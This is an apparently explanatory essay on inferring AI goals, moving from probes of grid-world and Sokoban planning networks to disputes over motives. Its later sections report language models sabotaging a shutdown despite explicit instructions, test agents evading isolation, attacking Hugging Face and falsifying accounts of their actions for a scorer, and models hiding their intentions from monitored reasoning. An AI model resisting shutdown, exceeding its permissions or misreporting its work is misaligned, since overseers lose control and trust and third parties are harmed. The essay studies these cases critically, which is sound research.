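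A second kind of probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't use earlier predictions to make later ones. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. But it got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time before the reasoning and less often afterwards. Random guessing would do so about once in a thousand attempts, which is a low standard because paths often run straight for several squares.

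The researchers think that reasoning shifts the model's activity away from the layout and the longer route and towards the next move. This fits their results, but we would expect the next move to be easier to read from this activity anyway once the model had written out its reasons for it.

They also used the decoded maps to investigate why the model made mistakes. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, so the model might have been heading for the goal but mistaken about where things were. In Bellot's work, behaviour is an uncertain guide to goals because of this possibility. A reliable map of the model's beliefs would help to distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal.

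However, the decoded map matched the model's moves less well overall than the real grid did (about 83 per cent against 87). There are also only four possible moves, and often two are equally good, so some of the model's mistakes would have matched even an inaccurate map by chance. The match improved when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but this also let more moves count as correct.

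As with the chess network, being able to read a fact from the model's activity doesn't show that the model uses that fact. The prompt described the entire grid, so we should expect later activity to contain some information about the grid even if that information doesn't affect the next move.

To test whether the model chooses its moves using the map that the probes found, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing one layer's activity in the part of the text where the map probes worked had no effect on the model's moves. Replacing every layer's activity changed the moves, but only at the description of the grid or immediately before the answer. Changing every layer at the description is very much like giving the model a different grid, so the experiments leave open whether the model uses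 the map.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Researchers have obtained this causal evidence for networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. The networks use a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. They learn from rewards and have no built-in model of what each move does or procedure for searching ahead. Yet they solve difficult puzzles, and solve more of them if they have extra time to compute before moving. This suggests planning, but rules of thumb could again explain the results.

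*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that such a network plans. It must form possible sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of its three layers. The researchers trained probes to read, from the numbers for a single square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Either answer could also be "never".

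The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. If the probes had been computing good moves themselves, the ones given only the board should have done about as well. The correct answers also depended on what this particular agent would do later, which the board alone doesn't show.

Together, the readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the readings predicted its eventual actions better. In some examples, a route disappeared after it ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. The evidence that the network evaluated its plans came mainly from examples like these, so it was weaker than the evidence that it formed them.

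The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. To make it take the long one, they altered the network's activity so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the start of the long route read as the agent's next direction. They counted a run as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

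| Layer altered | Walking the long way | Same, with random changes | Pushing the long way | Same, with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes had widely varying results, and some also sent the agent the long way. But the probe-based changes worked much more often, especially in the last layer. As with the chess network's look-ahead, the information the probes found was helping to select moves. The agent also followed the new route to the end, so the probe-based changes had not simply damaged the network.

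### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another network of the same design in more detail and found that they could read its plans without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. A high number in one of the "right" channels, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers identified 59 channels that held parts of the plan and 37 that mostly did other things.

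To test this division, they erased what a set of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Doing this to the 59 plan channels reduced the proportion of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't explain most of the difference.

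Taufeeque and colleagues also found a weakness in the earlier probes. When they edited the relevant channels to alter the agent's plan for its own movements, they could make the agent take a different action 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent when they used a probe. For box movements, the rates were much closer, at 86.3 and 82.5 per cent. The probes had relied partly on channels that varied with the plan but were not part of it, which made them less effective for changing the plan but no worse for reading it.

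The connections between channels show how the plan develops:

1. Short pieces of route appear next to the boxes and targets.
2. The pieces grow by a square or so at a time. A "right" on one square tends to produce a "right" on the next square along, and weaker connections allow the route to turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which makes room for another.
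4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon eliminated the other, but when they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both stayed active. They worked out the full account for one network and found the main components in four others trained separately.

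This supports the claim that the network plans, and it strengthens the part of Bush's case that relied on examples. The network extends a possible route, detects that a wall blocks it and gives it up, so it does more than recognise a familiar position and produce a stored response. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, an AI system that has learned to pursue goals through its own internal reasoning.

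### What behaviour settled and what it left open

In the maze, researchers could show from behaviour alone, by moving the cheese, that the network was not reliably seeking it. We learn little from this about how the network reached the corner, and Langosco and colleagues stress that a network can pursue the wrong goal without any internal search. In Sokoban, nobody seriously doubted what the network was trying to achieve, but its success at the puzzles couldn't establish that it planned. To test that, the researchers had to find the plan, change it and see whether the agent followed the new one.

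Researchers still needed behaviour to interpret what they found inside the networks. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on records of the agent's later moves, and they knew they had changed its plan because it took the longer route. The language model is the least settled case. Its behaviour shows that it can follow a goal to a new position and that an unnecessary key can distract it, but neither the behaviour nor the probes show that it uses an internal map to choose its moves.

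Saying that the Sokoban network compares routes and chooses the shorter to save steps predicts its behaviour well but is wrong about the mechanism. It is a natural explanation, because the network lost a little reward for every step in training and generally takes the shorter of two routes to a target. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the numbers in the plan channels don't represent a route's length. Routes grow at a limited speed, so a short one usually joins a box to a target first and then suppresses its rival.

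On Wright's analysis, the network may still take short routes in order to save steps, if training preserved this arrangement because it saved steps. But the network doesn't compare the lengths of the routes. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of how its plans grow to make it choose the longer of two routes.

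## Language-model agents with disputed motives: what an ascribed purpose claims

Researchers could change the Sokoban network's plan and watch the agent carry out the new one. People usually have to infer a language-model agent's motives from what it did and what it wrote while doing it. They have disagreed about two cases in particular. In 2025 tests, several models interfered when a computer was about to shut them down. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

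### Models that interfered with a shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown and kept working.

Palisade then tried firmer instructions, described in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. It asked the models to allow the shutdown, then told them they must, and finally added that this took priority over every other instruction. These instructions reduced the interference but did not end it in OpenAI's reasoning models.

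*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with shutdown. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. The position of the instruction mattered as well as its wording. Developers usually put standing instructions in a separate system prompt, but the models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often there than in the user's message.

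A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for another problem, which would let the shutdown happen.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
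| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The team also ran the last three versions on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, 500 times each. Neither model resisted.

The 7 per cent figure makes Gemini look more resistant to shutdown than it was, because in many of the other runs it tried to submit its answers early or save its work. Sometimes it did nothing, apparently because it took that as accepting the shutdown, so the clearer instructions also required it to ask for the next problem anyway. Finding no resistance in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a thousand.

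The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. Palisade's researchers largely agree, since they think the models were mostly trying to complete the task. But they point out that one can find a prompt to remove almost any behaviour, so finding one doesn't settle what caused the behaviour. Clarified instructions also vary in how well they work. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's in its own version of the test, they worked less well than the team's own.

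### What each purpose predicts

At least three purposes could explain why a model sabotages the shutdown in the original test. It may be trying to keep running for its own sake, to finish the problems, or to do what its instructions seem to ask for as a whole. These purposes predict different behaviour in other versions of the test.

| Purpose | Shutdown after the work is done | Shutdown takes precedence | Shutdown also wipes the model |
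|---|---|---|---|
| To keep running for its own sake | interferes | interferes, unless obedience matters more | interferes more |
| To finish the problems | complies | interferes, unless obedience matters more | no difference |
| To follow its instructions as a whole | complies | complies | no difference |

Gemini's behaviour is strong evidence that it has no powerful wish to keep running. The DeepMind team accepts that it doesn't rule out a mild one that a clear instruction overrides every time. Trying to follow all their instructions is a poor explanation of why some models interfered in up to 97 per cent of Palisade's trials after being explicitly told not to. A strong tendency to finish the task fits those results better. There is no reason to expect one explanation to cover all thirteen models.

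In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) suggest that tests like these mostly show models wavering between contradictory instructions. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. If it sometimes recommends one and sometimes the other, nobody will consider it dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues propose checking whether models waver just as often under an innocuous cover story like this one. If they do, the shutdown plays no special role in the wavering.

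Each of the three purposes also implies something different about the mechanism. A general wish to survive would have to be in the model before anyone gave it a task, so it should affect what the model does in unrelated work. A model that wants only to finish its problems could work out during the task, from the text it is given, that a machine that is switched off can't submit answers. It needs information about the effects of a shutdown, but no lasting attachment to its own existence. A model that is following its instructions needs some way to resolve conflicts between them, which may not involve any representation of itself.

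Some AI safety researchers think a model's goal of finishing its task is worrying enough. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a model could repeatedly conclude that it should stay on, even without a lasting motive to do so. Others reply that a better prompt can override a goal that comes from the prompt, but might not override one that the model brings to every task.

A model might also have learned in training to clear obstacles without representing the finished work, much as an overtrained rat presses a lever out of habit. Gemini's behaviour changed as soon as the instructions did, without further training, and a rat's habit would not have changed so quickly. But the comparison is imperfect, because the rats' experimenters spoiled the food and left the lever alone, whereas the new instructions both made the maths less important and told Gemini directly what to do. A model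 with no goal could have learned to respond to such an order.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test of intention that separates these purposes more cleanly. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so she intended the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would be just as keen to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

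Suppose three models all interfere with a shutdown, and we know how much each values having the answers submitted and how much it values still running tomorrow. For each model, the two values add up to 10 points. Disobeying an instruction subtracts 3, so interfering is worth 7. Complying is worth 0, because the answers are lost and the machine stays off. We can now guarantee that another machine will submit the answers, or that someone will restart this machine tomorrow, when the problems will be gone.

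| Model | Value of answers | Value of running tomorrow | Interfering | Complying, answers guaranteed | Complying, restart guaranteed | Complying, both guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finisher | 10 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Survivor | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mixed | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Once the answers are safe, complying is at least as good for the finisher as interfering, so the finisher intended to get the answers submitted. The survivor intended to be running tomorrow. For the mixed model, complying is at least as good as interfering only when both outcomes are guaranteed.

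Ward and colleagues allow for such cases by testing sets of outcomes. If an agent follows policy π, it intended the outcomes in a set *Y* if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

E[value of π] ≤ E[value of π′, with *Y* fixed as π would have left it]

and no smaller set would do. (E stands for the average over whatever chance might bring.) Without the requirement that the set be as small as possible, we could add any side effect to it, such as the electricity the machine used, and call that intended too.

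The test also counts an outcome as intended when it is only a means to something else. If we guarantee that the machine will stay on even when the model complies, complying is worth 10 points to all three models. By this test, then, all three intended to prevent the shutdown, including the finisher, for which being on tomorrow has no value. "It was trying to avoid being shut down" can be true of a model that has no wish to survive. Ward and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has fetched the coffee.

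The DeepMind version in which the shutdown came after the work nearly guarantees the answers, and all three models complied. A purer test would keep the shutdown in the middle of the work and tell the model that another machine will finish the problems. However, telling a language model something can have side effects, as two of Ward's examples with GPT-4 show. In one, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it answered his question. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get help to him, which seems right.

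In the other example, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. In the same way, a promise that another machine will finish the maths might alert a model that somebody is testing how it reacts to a shutdown.

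We seldom know what a model values, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that uses only behaviour. In this version, an agent intended an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. They admit that the behavioural version could apply to a very broad range of systems. A thermostat passes, since it turns the heater off when the sun keeps the room at 20 °C. Like Sehon's questions about where Joan would have gone for her wine, the behavioural test distinguishes purposes well but reveals little about what produces the behaviour.

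### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident began during an OpenAI cybersecurity test that was not designed to study motives. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

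Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), they judged that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

This motive makes sense only given a false belief. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents had found a shortcut to the right answers, but they had also read a paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would check how they had reached those answers. They hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and the answers the agents already had would have passed.

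The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote as they reasoned. For 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, the investigators used AI systems to tag every motive that appeared in each agent's reasoning.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
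| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents had between three and four tags each on average, and at least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the most common ones. We therefore can't conclude from the counts that the scorer mattered more than the solutions. The better evidence is that the agents already had the right answers, and many were sure that their task had no legitimate solution, so an agent that wanted only the answer had no reason to keep looking.

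We can again list the rival purposes with what each predicts and implies.

| Purpose | What the agent should do elsewhere | What this implies about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| To find out how the scorer works | stop once it knows that its answer will pass | a belief about the scorer affects what it does |
| To get the right answer | stop once it has the answer | information about the answer affects what it does, but it needs no belief about the scorer |
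| To help other agents | keep going when its own task is finished or hopeless, but not when it is alone | it responds to other agents' needs or requests |
| To gain access for its own sake | keep going after it has passed | a lasting tendency that doesn't depend on the task |

There is some evidence that the agents were trying to help one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. But many of those had little time left or thought they could no longer succeed. One agent, persuaded to give up a large remaining budget, reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An OpenAI researcher also said the agents had some training in collaboration. They may simply have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

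It is harder to test whether the agents wanted access for its own sake. Activity fell sharply on 12 July. By then the attack had produced nothing useful about the scorer, and one of the leading agents seemed to lose interest. But a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside them ended their runs, so we can't tell how many would have given up.

The obvious experiment is to tell the agents that a right answer will pass however they got it. If they then submit their answers and leave Hugging Face alone, they intended to get a pass. In a sense this guarantee was already true, but the agents didn't know about it, so it made no difference. Ward and colleagues make intention depend on the agent's beliefs for this reason. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the experiment on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated the model and restricted access to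 it after the incident. The investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have behaved as badly in other circumstances, which is where the rival purposes would lead to different behavior.

### What the models wrote about their reasons

Most of the evidence about the Hugging Face agents' motives comes from their own written reasoning. The DeepMind team relied on the same kind of evidence at first. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after a warning, its reasoning included the need to finish its main task or avoid losing its progress. The team treated this as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the instructions. The resistance disappeared, as the hypothesis predicted. The reasoning was a good guide in that case, but we know this only because of the experiment.

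Written reasoning can also help to produce an action, because a language model reads what it has written before it continues. This makes it different from an explanation that a person gives after acting. Researchers could test the reasoning's influence by editing it and checking whether the model's action changes.

Still, the reasoning may leave out some of what influenced the model. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. The models often switched to the suggested answer, but mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30 per cent of those cases. So if a model's reasoning never mentions survival, that is weak evidence that survival played no part. Summerfield and colleagues also cite work suggesting that models learn to keep their intentions out of the reasoning when developers monitor it to prevent cheating.

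At least a fifth of the Hugging Face agents in the records showed an interest in falsifying the account of their actions to fool the scorer, and about 7 per cent managed it on a small scale. Yet they discussed this openly in their reasoning, which they showed little interest in disguising. METR is not sure why. OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, so the agents may have learned that no scorer would look there and that they had less need to make it look good.

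The greater weakness is how the investigators read the records. These were far too long for three people, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They noticed no lies, but couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also didn't have time to check the motive tags carefully. If the tagging model repeated each agent's own account of itself, the figure of 97 out of 100 reflects how agents described their aims, and we would need to examine their conduct to judge whether those descriptions were right.

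### Over-reading and playing a part

Summerfield and colleagues think researchers have attributed schemes and motives to AI systems much too readily. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers thought she was describing it. Nobody had calculated how often such a pair of signs would occur by chance. Enthusiasm faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, did with the trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs demanding an orange.

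They complain that research on AI scheming relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. The shutdown research now stands up to these complaints fairly well. It includes over 100,000 trials, and the DeepMind team's comparisons provide the kind of control that was missing. Those controls also changed the conclusion, which supports the critics' general point.

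The Hugging Face incident had no control condition, but nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into misbehaving, and the damage was real. The instructions clearly told each agent to use only the intended flaw, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways round it. Mere confusion about what they were supposed to do is therefore a much less plausible explanation here than in the maths test.

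A deeper objection is that a language model has no single character whose motives we could discover. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to a skilled actor who can play a gangster or an autocrat. We can't infer from what the gangster does on stage what the actor wants or how the actor will behave at home. They therefore doubt that a model can be "pretending", since pretence requires a real identity behind the false one.

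On this view, a purpose belongs to the role the model is playing, so it should change when the role does. This can be tested, because a goal that survived large changes of role and cover story would be hard to explain as part of one character. Gemini showed signs of treating the shutdown test as a kind of game. In a third of the runs in which it didn't comply with the original test, its reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Among the smaller number of failures after a warning, the figure was 89 per cent.

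But the comparison with an actor is limited, because an actor who locks up dissidents on stage harms nobody, whereas the agents really did break into Hugging Face. To predict what such an agent will do next, we need to know its character's aim, whether or not the model itself has that aim. Some process in the model must also determine what a character with that aim would do. If the character wants to understand a scorer, information about the scorer has to affect the model's output, just as it would if the model itself had the motive.

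### Does a motive need anything inside?

Some philosophers would settle these disputes by asking which motives best explain the behaviour. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) sets out this position, called interpretationism, which is closely related to Dennett's intentional stance. On this view, people have beliefs, desires and intentions because attributing them explains what people do, and apples have none because attributing them explains nothing about apples. Some of what language models do is also easier to explain by such attributions than by the details of their programming, which gives an interpretationist evidence that models have these states too. In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman took the same approach to what ChatGPT wants.

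An interpretationist can draw a firmer conclusion about Gemini than the DeepMind team did. If "it wants to finish its work but gives way to clear orders" explains all the runs, a faint wish to survive explains nothing further, so there is no reason to ascribe one to Gemini. Someone who thinks that a desire is an inner state would say only that nobody has found such a wish yet. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at inner representations as well as dispositions to act, so on their approach someone who observed only behaviour could miss part of the answer. Arghal and colleagues add a practical reason for looking inside, since a system with bad goals might behave well during a test to serve those goals. Gemini's perfect record can't rule this out, because Gemini often raised the possibility of a trick in its reasoning.

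Shea argues that even real inner representations of goals are not enough for agency. A system also needs mechanisms for weighing its goals in a fairly stable way. Without them it can undermine its own goals, like a robot with a map that keeps switching between reaching its charger and avoiding people. Shea thinks these mechanisms matter more when a system has more complex ways of choosing what to do, because one action can then defeat the purpose of another in more ways. He doesn't require perfect coherence, since a good deal of incoherence is normal in people.

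By this standard, it matters what we count as the agent in the shutdown tests. Given the same warning each time, Gemini complied in 84 per cent of runs. If the agent is the model, it has no stable way of weighing its task against the order to allow a shutdown, and there may be no definite answer to what Gemini wants until someone clarifies the instructions. If each run is a separate agent, each could be fully coherent for the few minutes it lasts.

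The Hugging Face agents kept to their aims for much longer. Many worked on the scorer problem for days, and they developed conventions for asking one another to wait or stop so that they wouldn't spoil each other's work, though these didn't always prevent conflicts. One agent promised to give up its own task for an experiment that might help the others, then tried to delay. After another agent pressed it to keep its word, it compared what it would lose with what the rest would gain and apparently decided to go ahead. The agent had two conflicting goals and some means of settling the conflict, which is better evidence of a purpose in Shea's sense than a motive tag is. However, METR warns that the model reading the records may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.
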